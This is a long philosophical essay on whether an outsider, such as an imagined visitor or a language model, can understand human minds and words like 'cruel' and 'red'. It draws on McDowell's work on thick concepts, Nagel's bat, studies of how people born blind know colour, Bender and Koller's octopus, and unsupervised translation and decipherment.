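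Stich's argument, however, is about reporting a belief with a single sentence, and interpreters can use several. "Mrs. T. believes that McKinley was assassinated" is neither clearly true nor clearly false, but anyone who has read the description of her knows what state she was in. The visitor could describe the woman's belief this way too, by listing which connections it has and which of the visitor's own connections it lacks. How similar two thinkers are also varies by subject. Mrs. T. may have believed just what we do about the tea in front of her. The visitor might be quite unlike the townspeople when it comes to pain but very like them when it comes to arithmetic.

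Stich also criticised Dennett for relying too heavily on rationality. Dennett's interpreter starts by assuming that people are perfectly rational, then makes allowances. Dennett accepts that where people deceive themselves or hold contradictory beliefs, there may be no fact about exactly what they believe. Yet we can often easily tell what someone believes even when his reasoning is muddled. We know what a man who forgets to carry when adding is thinking, because we have made the same mistake ourselves. Similarity seems to explain this better than rationality does. If so, the visitor should find the townspeople's good reasoning easier to follow than their muddles.

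### How much the two have to share

The visitor and the townspeople have to share some standards of reasoning. Suppose the visitor thinks the woman believes that it is raining and that rain will soak her sheets, and that she wants them dry. If the visitor can't see that this gives the woman a reason to bring the sheets in, she might as well have credited her with any other beliefs. But this reasoning isn't specifically human, since any creature that wanted things and could act to get them would need to reason in much the same way. Ball adds that an interpreter should be ready to revise her own standards, even her logic, if the speaker's turn out to be better.

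The visitor can also make up for many differences. To predict what the man who forgets to carry will say when he adds 68 and 57, we do the sum ourselves and leave out the carried ten. The visitor could handle distinctively human habits of thought in the same way, by reasoning as she normally does and then correcting for how people differ from her.

This works well as long as the corrections are few or follow a pattern. If people's reasoning differed from hers at almost every step, and she couldn't describe the differences briefly, she would need a complete theory of human thinking. Heal doubts that there is such a theory that humans could know. But the visitor has as much time as she likes and a record of every brain in the town, so a theory too long for us might not be too long for her. She could use it to predict what people would conclude, though she would be a mindreader in Butterfill's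 sense wherever she couldn't follow their reasons.

### What would decide between theory and simulation

Psychological experiments can test the claim that people predict one another by using their own minds to simulate other people's. If they do, their predictions should reproduce the oddities of their own thinking. In 1975 the psychologist Ellen Langer reported selling one-dollar lottery tickets to office workers. Those who had chosen their ticket later asked for $8.67 on average to sell it, whereas those who had been handed one asked for $1.96. Stich and Shaun Nichols pointed out that people who hear about this experiment tend not to expect the result, although they ought to if they were using their own decision-making as a model.

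Heal replied that simulation only covers steps that make sense in view of what a person thinks. Having picked a ticket yourself is no reason to think it more valuable, so she would not expect simulation to reveal the effect. This reply is fair, but it means failures of this kind can't count against her view. *Cognitive Penetrability Rationality and Restricted Simulation* examines her treatment of such experiments and recommends distinguishing the processes people might use instead of asking which side is right. People may well reason through the bus case for themselves but rely on a rule of thumb about lottery tickets.

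A better test of Heal's claim would use an interpreter who can't think about the subject at all. Suppose someone with no grasp of chess hears what a player thinks about a position and has to predict what the player will conclude. If she could do this reliably for new positions, without asking anyone or relying on remembered games, Heal would be wrong. If people always did better at such tasks the better they understood the subject, that would support Heal.

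The Martians are not a counterexample to Heal's claim. *Rethinking Co-cognition*, a reply to Heal, makes clear that her claim is about how we get from some of a person's thoughts to others. The Martians start from particles. To refute her, a Martian would have to learn that Mr. Gardner believed the wine shop was shut, and work out from this what he would think next, without being able to think about shops. But it is hard to see how such a Martian could have learnt that he believed this.

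## Words for values and sensations

The visitor can follow the baker's reasoning about rain and wet sheets because she can think about them herself. It is less clear that she can think about cruelty if suffering has never mattered to her, or about the colour red if she has never seen anything. Philosophers who deny that she could understand "cruel" base their argument on how people extend the word to new acts, while those who deny that she could understand "red" base theirs on what it is like to see the colour.

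### McDowell's outsider

In *Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following* (1981), McDowell attacked non-cognitivism, a view that would make the visitor's task fairly easy. Non-cognitivists hold that when we call an act wrong or cruel, we express an attitude towards it rather than only describing it. R. M. Hare applied this to thick concepts by treating description and evaluation as separate parts of their meaning. Croom's *Thick Concepts, Non-Cognitivism, and Wittgenstein’s Rule-Following Considerations* gives Allan Gibbard's example of an imaginary tribe, the Kumi, who have the word "gopa". A Kumi who sees that someone has killed an outsider in the face of danger concludes that the act was gopa, and then that they should all glory in it. If "cruel" worked like "gopa", the visitor could learn the descriptive part of its meaning and ignore the rest.

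McDowell imagines a close-knit moral community whose members have a word for some virtue. If the word has a separate descriptive part, an outsider could learn which new acts the members would apply it to "without even embarking on an attempt to make sense of their admiration" (quoted in Blomberg 2007, *Disentangling The Thick Concept Argument*). McDowell finds this implausible. He accepts that an outsider could predict how members will use the word without sharing their admiration, but he doubts that anyone could do so without trying to understand it.

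His reason is that the acts may have nothing in common that we can describe in neutral terms. If one act is cruel and another is not, they must also differ in some way that we can describe without evaluating them, but it doesn't follow that all cruel acts are alike in any such way. Simon Blackburn called this possibility "shapelessness". Väyrynen's *Shapelessness in Context* quotes examples from Margaret Little. Kicking a dog, teasing a sensitive person and forgetting to invite someone to a party can all be cruel, whereas a doctor who causes pain during a spinal tap is not being cruel. Simon Kirchin adds that refusing chocolate to a child who badly wants it may be cruel, but kind if the chocolate would rot her teeth. If someone has just hurt her feelings, giving her the chocolate may be kinder after all.

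The visitor might look for a formula, such as "causing pain without any benefit to the sufferer", which covers the dog and excludes the spinal tap. But this also covers a boxer who hits his opponent, and it leaves out a man who mocks his dying father behind his back. She could add exceptions for consent and for victims who never find out, but the next case might need another. Croom makes the same point about "courageous". If the word meant showing strength and determination in the face of conflict, a man determined enough to slap every crying baby in a hospital so that he could read would be courageous. We could require that the determination not be callous or foolish, but "callous" and "foolish" are evaluative words too.

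Blomberg sets out McDowell's argument roughly as follows:

1. People apply at least some evaluative words correctly or incorrectly, and are not merely letting off steam.
2. If non-cognitivism is true, a word that people apply correctly must pick out a kind of thing that exists independently of anyone's values.
3. An outsider could in principle learn to recognise any kind of this sort.
4. At least one of these evaluative words is such that an outsider could not learn what it applies to.
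5. So non-cognitivism is false.

Gibbard and Blackburn, who are non-cognitivists themselves, reject premise 2, which doesn't concern the visitor. Hare rejected premise 4, which concerns the visitor directly. He imagined being a hard-bitten man who doesn't care about kindness but can recognise the qualities that other people call kind. If this man met someone with very similar qualities, he could predict that other people would call that person kind too.

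Blomberg objects that Hare assumes "kind" already has a purely descriptive sense, which McDowell denies. Unlike McDowell's outsider, Hare's man has also presumably lived among people who value kindness and knows why they do, even if he doesn't value it himself. His success would show that someone can apply the word without sharing the attitude, which McDowell had already allowed.

Blomberg concludes that the argument is remarkably weak for one that philosophers use so often, since it rests on a contestable intuition about what an outsider could do. Even if the intuition is sound, it doesn't exclude the visitor, because she does try to make sense of what the townspeople admire and condemn. If McDowell is right, she can't learn "cruel" just by sorting movements and injuries, and must find out what suffering means to these people. But he gives no reason to think she has to care about it as they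 do.

### Whether there has to be a pattern

In *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith (2000) emphasise how much our moral judgements depend on descriptive information. For example, we learn that a woman broke a promise and judge that she acted wrongly. When we hear that she had to break it to save a life, we change our minds. Then we discover that many more people died because she broke it, and we return to our first judgement.

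Jackson, Pettit and Smith argue from this kind of dependence that the acts a moral word covers share a pattern, as Tsu (2012) explains in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*. People learn a moral word from a finite number of examples and go on to apply it to new cases. Jackson, Pettit and Smith think the best explanation is that the examples have something in common and that learners have come to recognize it. If the acts we call right had no pattern when described in neutral terms, they argue, it would be incredible that we apply the word so consistently.

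The pattern need not be a single shared feature. Wittgenstein observed that games have no one thing in common, only overlapping similarities. For example, tennis and chess have two opposing sides, chess and patience take place on a table, and patience and throwing a ball against a wall need only one player. Jackson, Pettit and Smith would reply that all four games still share the property of either having two sides, taking place on a table, or needing only one player. The real pattern would have to be more complicated, because it must exclude things like breakfast, which also takes place on a table, and it might be too complicated for anyone to state.

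Tsu defends McDowell against this argument. People may agree about new cases only because they share the routes of interest and feeling that Cavell described, while the acts share nothing that an outsider could detect. Tsu's example is a grown man in China who puts on a colourful costume and dances for his aged parents, which local people see as filial piety. A foreigner might watch several such performances and notice everything they have in common, but still have no idea why they count as piety. Jackson, Pettit and Smith have not produced the pattern that they claim must exist in the acts, and McDowell claims only that there need not be one.

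They could reply that people often rely on patterns they can't state, as speakers do with the grammar of their own language. Tsu asks in return how anyone could learn a pattern that complicated, and points out that the psychologist Eleanor Rosch explained how people learn concepts without such a pattern. On her theory, we learn what typical examples are like and compare other cases with them, which is why people take longer to recognise that a penguin is a bird than that a robin is. Tsu also gives the example of jadeite and nephrite, which people consistently call jade even though the two have different structures and chemical compositions. This parallel is weak, however, because an outsider could learn "jade" by learning to recognise two minerals, and nobody could learn "cruel" from so short a list.

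The visitor may not need to know which side is right. The townspeople have finite brains, so whatever enables them to apply "cruel" to new acts must be in their brains in some form. The acts they would call cruel therefore fit a pattern of one kind, because they would all produce a certain response in brains like theirs. McDowell could accept this, because it puts the pattern in us and not in the acts. For Jackson, Pettit and Smith, the pattern would explain how finite creatures agree. The visitor, who has a record of every brain in the town, could use it to calculate what the townspeople would say about a practical joke.

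But this tells her only what they would call cruel, and people can be wrong about what is cruel. Suppose the townspeople's great-grandparents enjoyed watching dogs attack a chained bear and saw nothing cruel in it, but the townspeople now say it was cruel all along. The visitor can calculate both verdicts and the process that led from one to the other. To see the change as the correction of a mistake and not just a change of taste, she would have to follow the reasons that persuaded people, which means thinking about what was happening to the bear.

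### "Horse" and "painful"

Väyrynen argues that the difficulty has little to do with value. We can't reliably tell which new acts are cruel from neutral descriptions of past cruel acts, but he thinks this shows at most that we can't say what cruel acts have in common without using the concept of cruelty. The same may be true of many other words. Philosophers have had trouble defining even "horse" and "red" in independent terms, and "painful" seems no easier. Biologists also classify parts of organisms in ways that may have no counterpart at the level of genes and cells. Removing a gene may not affect an organism's development, because other genes can do the same job, while removing a small group of cells may disrupt it badly.

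McDowell might welcome this result, since he held that even the rule for continuing a number series can't be grasped from outside the practice of those who follow it. Väyrynen replies that anyone who responds this way must rely on a very general and controversial view about language instead of a special fact about words such as "cruel".

If the difficulty is so general, it is also less of a threat to the visitor. People learn to recognise horses without a definition, and she could presumably do the same, because horses resemble one another in ways that her instruments can detect. The lack of a neutral definition of "cruel" is therefore not enough to prevent her from learning the word. McDowell needs to add that only someone who understands the concern behind the word can see how cruel acts resemble one another. In *Shapelessness and the Thick* (2011), Roberts defends a view of this kind.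 She finds it implausible that an outsider could learn to mimic how insiders use an evaluative concept without engaging with their evaluations. She thinks this is readily explained if there is no neutral classification for the outsider to detect.

Väyrynen suggests that some of the apparent disorder comes from mixing up contexts. An old redwood and an old bumblebee don't have the same age, so someone who collected old things from every conversation in the town would find no common age. Once we know that people are talking about redwoods, the pattern is simple. Something similar may be true of "selfish". On one account, a selfish person prefers her own happiness to a greater amount of happiness for others, and how much greater depends on the context. If the context sets the difference at, say, ten units, anyone who can measure happiness can pick out the selfish choices without disapproving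 of them.

"Cruel" is probably harder, since it seems to depend on several things, such as how much someone suffers and whether anyone intended the suffering. Väyrynen thinks a context may also fix the weights of several factors. People hiring a philosopher, for example, may agree that clarity and originality matter more than rigour, and can then judge candidates they have not met. The visitor would still have to discover the townspeople's weights, which they seldom state and which may change when the victim is a child or when everyone involved is laughing. To understand why the weights change, she again has to know what matters to the people concerned.

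### Evaluative words in language models

Some of these claims can be tested with large language models. A language model is a program that learns from a vast amount of text to predict how a passage will continue. It had no childhood in which people scolded it for bad behavior, so it looks a little like a real outsider.

*One Model, Many Morals* (2025) tests a range of models in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish, with questions that include the Justice and Virtue parts of ETHICS, an existing collection. Each Virtue question describes what someone did and names a trait, and the model has to say whether the person showed that trait. McDowell thought his outsider could not do a task much like this. In English, the larger models in families such as Llama and Qwen generally matched the human answers better than the smaller ones. But the same model could do well in English and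 very badly in another language, and the weak language varied from model to model.

A person who knows both English and Hindi and can recognise cruelty when it is described in English can also recognise it when the same act is described in Hindi. The models' uneven results suggest that their success depended partly on the wording, but don't prove it, because a model may just be worse at Hindi or misinterpret the instructions. Success in English is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the ETHICS questions have been public for years and some models may already have been trained on them.

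*Value Entanglement* (2026) reports that some language models conflate different kinds of good. Some of its test sentences vary separately in morality and grammar. For example, a speaker says that she bought a new phone although her current one still works adequately, and in another version she says that she "buyed" it. The mistake makes the sentence less grammatical but doesn't change the morality of the purchase. A model that conflated the two when applying the word "cruel" might agree with people about acts described in correct English, but misjudge the same acts when the description contained grammatical mistakes.

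If a future model applied "cruel" to every new case just as the townspeople do, that would be strong evidence against the view that only a creature with human feelings can apply the word, assuming the model has none. McDowell's claim is narrower, because it concerns an outsider who makes no attempt to understand the community's concerns. A language model's training text is full of people explaining those concerns, as when they say why a joke was cruel, apologise for it, or insist that the victim found it funny too. A model could have learnt to use "cruel" from these explanations, so its success would not show that cruel acts share a pattern that can be described in neutral terms.

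A better test of McDowell's claim would remove all evaluative words and reasons from the training text and describe acts only as movements, injuries and sounds. The experimenters would then label some acts as cruel and others as not cruel, and ask the model about quite different kinds of acts. If it gave the same answers as people, Jackson, Pettit and Smith would have good evidence for their pattern. Failure would be weaker evidence against the pattern, which might exist but be too complicated for that model to find.

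### The bat and the word "red"

Nagel chose bats for his best-known argument because they are mammals, so few people doubt that they have experiences, but they perceive the world very differently from us. Most bats send out high-pitched shrieks and use the echoes to detect the distance, size, shape and texture of objects. None of our senses works like this. Nagel can imagine having webbed arms, catching insects in his mouth and hanging upside down in an attic all day. This tells him only what it would be like for him to behave like a bat, but he wants to know what it is like for the bat. He argues that a full description of the bat's nervous system would not tell him, because an experience can be understood only from a point of view similar to that of the creature having it.

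One can turn this into an argument about the word "red":

1. To understand "red" fully, one must know what red things look like.
2. To know what red things look like, one must have had visual experiences, or experiences similar enough to imagine them from.
3. The visitor has had no such experiences.
4. So she cannot fully understand "red".

Nagel's argument supports premise 2 and casts doubt on using comparisons to get round it. *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* mentions a blind man in John Locke's *Essay* of 1690 who said that scarlet was like the sound of a trumpet. Nagel thought that anyone who had heard a trumpet and seen red would know that this comparison is of little use. He was more hopeful about describing the structure of perception, such as which colours are more alike. He thought that someone blind from birth might learn this from an objective description, though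 the description would leave something out.

Premise 1 is about a word and needs separate support. In §293 of the *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein imagines that everyone has a box containing something they call a "beetle", and that nobody can look into anyone else's box. People could still have a use for the word even if the boxes contained different things or nothing at all, and the contents would play no part in that use. If the look of red is like the beetle, someone who has never experienced it could still learn the word "red". A defender of premise 1 can answer that sighted people use the look of a tomato to decide whether it is red, so their experience affects how they use the word. But the visitor could reach the same decision with an instrument.

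### What people born blind know about colour

People born blind live among sighted speakers but never see a colour. If premise 1 is true, their grasp of colour words should be poor in some way beyond their inability to see which things are red.

In 2019 Judy Kim, Marina Bedny and a colleague at Johns Hopkins University published a study of what blind people know about how animals look. According to the news site Inverse, they tested 20 blind and 20 sighted adults. The participants ranked animals by size and height, grouped them by shape, skin texture and colour, and picked the odd one out from sets of animals. On most of these tasks the blind participants did about as well as the sighted ones.

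*Haptic Compensation in Blind People’s Conceptual Representations* reports some differences between the groups. Both judged elephants and rhinos to be larger than bears and cows, but only the sighted participants judged bears to be larger than cows. The groups disagreed most about colour, even though sighted people found the animals' colours easier to describe than their shapes or textures. If blind people learnt what animals look like mainly by remembering descriptions, one would expect them to know colour best. Kim and her colleagues concluded that the blind participants had instead worked out much of an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is and where it lives.

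An earlier study by Connolly and colleagues found a similar gap between knowing colours and using them. Most of its blind participants could say what colour various fruits and vegetables were, though a few made many mistakes. But the blind participants didn't use colour when they sorted the fruits and vegetables into groups.

Locke thought that a blind person might learn that marigolds are yellow without understanding what colour is. *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Aheimer and colleagues, 2021) found nearly the opposite. Blind participants were less likely than sighted people to say that bananas are yellow or that stop signs are red. But both groups judged that two bananas, or two stop signs, are more likely to be the same colour than two cars are, and they gave similar explanations: bananas get their colour from the kind of thing they are, stop signs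 need theirs to do their job, and people can paint a car any colour they like. Barratt, summarising the study for the British Psychological Society, reports that the blind participants could make such inferences about new objects if they knew the objects' category. She adds that this knowledge almost certainly comes from language.

People can understand how colour works without having seen any, and may do so even when they don't know what colour a particular thing is. But their understanding need not depend on the same processes as a sighted person's. *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* describes an experiment in which sighted and blind people judged how similar various colours were while a scanner recorded their brain activity. Activity in part of the visual cortex reflected how similar the colours were in the sighted participants, while activity in an area associated with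 language did so in the blind participants.

Blind people share even some of the odder associations of colour words. Sighted people tend to say that red is heavier than yellow. *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?* (Barilari, de Heering and colleagues, 2018) found that people who had been blind from an early age say so too, but to a lesser extent. Talking to sighted people may be enough to pick up the association, and seeing the colours seems to strengthen it.

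None of these experiments shows that blind people know what red looks like, and Nagel would say that they don't. But the experiments make premise 1 hard to accept unless "fully" means "including the look". If a blind woman says that her coat is red and the shop assistant says it is brown, they disagree about the same property of the same coat, and she may be right. They could not disagree in this way if "red" meant something different to each of them.

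The visitor is worse placed than the blind woman, who has been talking to her neighbours since she was two and has four of their five senses. Her one advantage is a record of the light that every banana in the town reflects. The experiments show that someone who lacks one sense can still learn the words connected with it if she shares the rest of her neighbours' lives, but not whether someone who shares hardly any of their lives can learn them too.

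### How closely models match human ratings of words

A language model that has learnt only from text has no senses and no body. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared how models and people rate about 4,442 words. The human ratings came from two collections, with 829 and 3,500 participants. Some scales measured qualities unrelated to the senses or movement, such as how pleasant a word's meaning is. Others measured how strongly people experience a thing through sight, smell or another sense, or how much they use their hands, feet or other body parts when dealing with it.

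The models' ratings were most like people's on the scales unrelated to the senses or movement, less like them on the sensory scales, and hardly like them at all on the scales for parts of the body. Models that had also learnt from images came closer to people on the visual scales. Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025) welcome this in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations* as a way to separate what people learn from language from what they learn through their senses.

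The result seems to confirm that text leaves out knowledge people get from their bodies, but this may be because people seldom write it down, not because it can't be put into words. Everyone knows which parts of the body they use to climb a ladder or blow out a candle, so people rarely mention them. The models that Xu and colleagues tested are also several generations old.

Newer work suggests that models can close the gap without experience. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* reports that Wu and colleagues further trained models on some of the human sensorimotor ratings, which substantially improved their performance. The training gave the models examples of how people answer such questions, from which they could work out more of the answers for other words, still without eyes or hands. The visitor's record contains far more examples of what people do with their senses and bodies, so she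 should be able to predict human ratings very well, even if she doesn't know what it is like to smell a rose.

High agreement on these scales also wouldn't show that a model could apply the words to actual cases. A model can rate the meaning of "cruel" as very unpleasant, just as people do, and still be unable to tell whether a particular practical joke was cruel.

### Prediction, translation and participation

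The evidence from language models is mainly about prediction. The models can often predict how people will apply an English trait word or rate a word's meaning, and they improve when given examples of people's answers. This counts against the view that predicting how people use such words requires human feelings or senses. It doesn't show that one could predict this without learning about people's concerns, since the training text is full of them. The visitor could make her predictions from the townspeople's brains, so prediction is the least doubtful grade for her.

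"Red" is easier to translate than "cruel". The visitor can match "red" with a description of how surfaces reflect light, provided it allows for the way human eyes group different mixtures of light together. The studies of blind speakers suggest that such a match can capture what the word is about, because speakers who have never seen red can still talk about the same property as everyone else. If McDowell is right, the visitor has no neutral description to match with "cruel". She could instead learn why people use the word and then adopt it, as travellers do with foreign words that have no equivalent. Language models are little evidence of whether this would work for her, because they learn our words directly, without having to match them with words of their own.

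Only the blind speakers clearly participate. They use colour words with their neighbours, explain why things have the colours they do, and draw conclusions about objects nobody has described to them. They still have to ask someone whether a tomato is red, but sighted people also rely on others for much of what they say about distant or invisible things. To participate in talk about cruelty, the visitor would have to do more than give the usual verdicts, because the townspeople sometimes argue about whether a joke was cruel, and one of them may persuade the rest that they have all been wrong. She could join these arguments only if she could offer reasons they would recognise as being about the victim.

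## What can be learned from text and structure alone

Suppose the visitor loses her record of the town and keeps only a transcript of everything its people have said and written. She can no longer check what the weather was when the woman in the bakery said "It's raining". She has only those words, the sentences around them, and millions of others. A language model trained only on text starts in much the same position, as does a scholar with tablets in a script nobody can read.

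### The octopus on the cable

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), argue that nobody could learn meaning from form alone, where form is the observable side of a language, such as marks on a page. They define meaning as a set of pairs (*e*, *i*), where *e* is an expression and *i* is a communicative intent, something a speaker can use *e* to get across. To understand *e* is to work out *i*. Dictionary meanings help but are rarely enough. When a photographer asks someone to "do a Napoleon", the listener has to realise that the photographer wants a hand tucked inside the coat.

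"Climbing towards NLU" (Bender and Koller, 2020) presents a thought experiment in which two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages by telegraph. A highly intelligent octopus taps the underwater cable. He knows no English and has never seen anything on land, but he is very good at detecting statistical patterns, and in time he can predict B's replies. Then he cuts the cable and answers in B's place. He handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult she has invented, he replies "Cool idea, great job!", because B used to say that about similar messages. A may be satisfied with this reply, but only because she supplies its meaning herself. Later, a bear chases A, who has only a couple of sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus can't help her because he has no idea what sticks or bears are.

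The story's argument is that meaning connects forms with something outside language, and that the octopus cannot learn this connection from forms alone, which are all he has. Listening for longer would not help, because it would only give him more forms.

Bender and Koller gave the message about the bear to GPT-2, a 2019 language model, which generated the reply "You're not going to get away with this!" Today's chatbots give sensible advice about bears. Millière and Buckner (2026) report in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that language models now reliably pass short, controlled Turing tests, in which a judge has to tell a machine from a person by conversation. Bender and Koller thought that a system without meaning would need to memorise infinitely many replies to keep up with what people want to say. They were wrong about how far training on text could improve a machine's performance.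 But their argument is about understanding, and a defender can say that the newer models, like the octopus, still don't understand what they produce, even though they imitate conversation much better.

Their example of Java raises a more serious difficulty. They imagine a model trained on all the Java code on GitHub and then asked what a program will output. They say the model couldn't know, because the code doesn't show what a computer does with it. But they concede that the code on GitHub includes unit tests, which state what a piece of code should return for a given input. They call this partial grounding, and say that a learner could use it only if its designers had equipped it to recognise such tests.

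Yet a unit test is also text, and many passages in ordinary writing work similarly. For example, a recipe has the instruction to bake the cake for an hour, and a reader comments underneath that it was burnt after an hour. The visitor's transcript would contain thousands of such pairs of instructions and results. These pairs limit what "cake", "bake" and "burnt" could mean, even though they don't show her a cake.

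Bender and Koller also appeal to research on children. Dutch children who choose to watch German television don't learn German from it, and babies in English-speaking homes learnt to tell Mandarin sounds apart when a Mandarin speaker played with them, but not from recordings. These findings are good evidence about how human children learn, but weak evidence about what an octopus or a visitor could learn, since neither has to learn as a baby does.

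### Meaning as a place in a web of words

*Meaning without reference in large language models* (Piantadosi and Hill, 2022) rejects the assumption that meaning depends on a link to objects. We understand "perpetual motion machine", although no such machine can exist. We also understand "postage stamp" without having considered every possible stamp. A country might issue stamps made of glass, or stamps larger than a house, and intelligent ants might use pheromones. We would recognise all of these as stamps because their users pay for them and attach them to letters to have the letters delivered. On this view, called conceptual role theory, "stamp" gets its meaning from its connections with "pay", "letter" and "deliver". When credit cards appeared, people knew at once that they could buy stamps with them, because they already connected "stamp" with "pay".

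Text is good evidence of how concepts are connected, because people use those concepts to produce it. Piantadosi and Hill compare learning these connections from text to working out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements, which is possible because gravity produces them. They treat reference as one part of a word's role, which matters for some words and not for others. The octopus doesn't know what a coconut looks like, but people meant something by "water" before they knew it was H₂O.

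Millière and Buckner list several difficulties for this reply. If a word's meaning depends on the whole web, any change to the web could change every meaning, so the arrival of credit cards might have altered what "letter" meant. It is also unclear whether a model that has learnt which words tend to occur together has learnt which thoughts follow from which. In the philosopher Ned Block's version of the theory, the web connects perception with action, but a model trained only on text has neither in any straightforward sense.

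"And" should be the easiest case for conceptual role theory, since it refers to nothing. Its role consists of a few rules: from two sentences one may infer their conjunction, and from a conjunction one may infer either part. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) denies that "and" has any meaning when a language model produces it. This seems too strict if the model follows the rules. One could test whether it does by giving it sentences with invented words, such as "The blick is torn and the dax is green", and checking whether it draws the right conclusions and no others. If it does so for any invented words, it meets the theory's conditions for meaning something by "and". "Coconut" is harder, because knowing that coconuts grow on palms and contain milk doesn't help someone for whom "palm" and "milk" are also just words.

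### Words that refer through other people

Another reply accepts that meaning often involves reference, but denies that each speaker has to establish it for herself. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, imagine that Luke has read only one sentence about the mathematician Peano: "In 1931, Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". The sentence is false, because Gödel proved this. Luke therefore knows nothing that would pick Peano out, but he can still use the name to refer to him, for example when he asks where Peano was born. On Mandelkern and Linzen's account, which follows a tradition going back to Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam, "Peano" refers to Peano because a history connects the community's use of the name to the man. If one false sentence is enough to connect Luke to this history, a model that has processed thousands of sentences about Peano may be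 connected to it too.

In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) compare a model's output to a copy of a book. The copy has meaning because a causal chain links it to an original that a person wrote, even if nobody supervises the copying. Even a crude program that strings together long runs of words from existing texts produces meaningful words in this way. The case is less clear for a program that picks single words by frequency, whose sentences may be more like sand dunes that the wind has blown into the shape of writing.

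Kripke's account requires not only a causal chain but also that a speaker who picks up a name intend to use it for the same thing as the person she got it from. It is doubtful that a language model intends anything. Millière and Buckner describe two answers. Koch argues that a model's design takes the place of this intention, because training makes the model continue past usage. Pepp drops the requirement, since people can pass on a name mechanically. New names are harder to explain because there is no earlier use to inherit. For example, a model can make a picture out of typed characters and invent a name for one part of it. Lederman and Mahowald suggest that we may credit the model with the intention to name something if that intention best explains what it does, much as Dennett credits people with beliefs.

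In *Consciousness, normativity, and intrinsic meaning in large language models*, Krzanowski (2025) objects to the idea of inherited meaning. He imagines someone who doesn't understand Egyptian hieroglyphs but copies them carefully enough for an Egyptologist to read. He adds that a model trained on grammatical nonsense would write fluent nonsense and couldn't tell it from meaningful text.

The copier passes on meaning without understanding it. But Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim that a model understands. They point out that Bender and Koller ask whether a model could *learn* how words are related to things, while their own question is only whether the model's words *are* related to things. So both sides could be right. If the visitor repeated "It's raining" from her transcript, her words might be about rain even though she didn't know what rain was. Mandelkern and Linzen's account also gives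 the right result for the nonsense, which has no history connecting it with anything.

### Matching two languages by shape

Some programs learn to translate between two languages from a separate collection of text in each, with no dictionary or translated sentences. Bender and Koller mention these programs, which might seem to refute their argument.

Such a program starts by giving every word a list of numbers, so that words people use in similar contexts get similar lists. The numbers can be treated as coordinates, which makes each word a point and the language a cloud of points. The similarity between two words is close to 1 when people use them in nearly the same contexts, and close to 0 when the words have little to do with each other. A single coordinate has no meaning by itself, because rotating the whole cloud changes the coordinates but not the similarities. People in most places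 mention rain together with umbrellas more often than with violins, so the clouds of different languages have roughly the same shape. The program rotates one language's cloud until it fits over another's, then pairs each word with the nearest word from the other language.

Suppose there are only three words in each language, with these similarities:

| English pair | Similarity | Foreign pair | Similarity |
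|---|---|---|---|
| rain, umbrella | 0.9 | sard, tol | 0.9 |
| umbrella, bread | 0.5 | tol, mip | 0.5 |
| rain, bread | 0.2 | sard, mip | 0.2 |

Only one of the six ways to match the three English words with the three foreign words fits all three rows. "Umbrella" is the only English word in both the 0.9 pair and the 0.5 pair, and "tol" is the only foreign word in both, so they match. The other words in the 0.9 pairs are "rain" and "sard", so they match too, which leaves "bread" for "mip". The last row confirms this. ("Umbrella" is closer to "bread" than "rain" is because people buy both umbrellas and bread.)

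Now suppose that the similarity in the last row is 0.5 in both languages. "Bread" must still be "mip", because it is the word outside the 0.9 pair. But "rain" and "umbrella" now have the same similarities to the other words, so "sard" could be either, and two matchings fit perfectly. A fourth word, such as "cloud", would distinguish them if it were closer to "rain" than to "umbrella". Ten words have 3,628,800 possible matchings, but the right one has to fit 45 similarities, so accidental ties become less likely as the vocabulary grows.

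In real languages the similarities never agree exactly, so the program has to look for the matching with the smallest overall error. Guillaume Lample, Alexis Conneau and colleagues published a well-known program of this kind in 2017. Its top-ranked Spanish translation was right for about four in five of the English words they tested, but its top-ranked Chinese one was right for only about one in three.

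Bender and Koller say that if such programs became as accurate as ordinary translation software, they would show that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. That seems right, because even a unique matching connects words only with words. Someone who knew neither language in the table would learn that "sard" goes with "rain", but not that either has to do with water. Davidson gives a similar example, of a person who learns from a dictionary which Finnish sentence translates which Hungarian one. Every similarity would also stay the same if we reshuffled what all the words refer to, as in Putnam's argument. But a reader who already knows English learns what all three foreign words mean.

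The side she already understands doesn't have to be a language. Piantadosi and Hill cite research in which a model trained only on text recovered much of the structure of colour, such as which colours are more alike. In other research, models given a few examples connecting words with the things they stand for worked out many of the remaining connections. Suppose someone can measure light and knows how humans group it, but doesn't know any English colour words. If we show her which samples are red and which are yellow, and she learns from text that "orange" falls between those two words, she can guess which samples are orange.

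If the visitor got her record back, she could search the transcript for words that relate to one another as her existing concepts of water, bodies, numbers and movement do. This should work well for "rain" and "seven", but it would not give her the meaning of "cruel" if she had no corresponding concept.

### Lost scripts and whales

Decipherers have used similarities of structure in practice. Scribes on the Syrian coast wrote Ugaritic, a relative of Hebrew, in an alphabet of wedge-shaped signs. In 1952 Michael Ventris showed that Linear B, a script from Crete and mainland Greece, recorded an early form of Greek. In 2019 Jiaming Luo, Yuan Cao and Regina Barzilay tested a decipherment program on both in *Neural Decipherment via Minimum-Cost Flow*.

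The program received a list of words in the lost language and another in a known relative, without being told which words matched. It looked for cognates, words descended from the same older word. Sounds tend to change in regular ways, so a sign that corresponds to a certain Greek syllable in one word should usually do so in others. The program used its current guesses about the signs to pair up words, then used the pairs to improve those guesses. It beat the best earlier result on Ugaritic by 5.5 percentage points and found the right Greek counterpart for 67.3 per cent of the cognates in Linear B.

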